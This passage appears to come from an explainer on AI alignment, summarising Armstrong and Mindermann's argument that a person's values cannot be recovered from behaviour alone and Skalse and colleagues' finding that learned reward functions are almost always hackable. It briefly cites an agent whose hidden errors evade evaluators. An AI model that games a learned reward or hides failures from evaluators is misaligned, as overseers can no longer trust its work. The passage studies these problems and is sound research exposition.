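Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. A program that reproduces the worker's behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to describe a worker who acts purely from habit. A realistic account of a forgetful person with many other biases needs a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so every sensible explanation has a counterpart of similar length in which the person wants the opposite. A system that acts on the wrong explanation can do very badly, much as an agent can when any of its observed rewards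 may be corrupt.

Parts of this argument are only semi-formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. An obvious reply is that people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that observation does not provide. One such assumption might be that when the worker says "I forgot again", leaving the cups was a mistake.

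Learning can therefore work if designers build in such assumptions. The correct values still exist in this model, and the theorem rules out only one way of finding them. Assumptions about how people choose may hold across many tasks, so a good set could save a great deal of specification. But a wrong assumption would affect every task that relied on it, and more data about behaviour would not reveal the mistake. As the CUDA example showed, feedback can also remain ambiguous even when the designer knows exactly what the evaluator believes.

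Skalse and colleagues expect learned reward functions to be hackable in almost every case, because an unhackable one would have to rank all policies exactly as the true objective does. They recommend using learned reward functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Validation helps because people can often recognise bad behaviour that they could not have ruled out in advance. It helps least with failures the evaluator cannot see, such as the installation agent's hidden errors.
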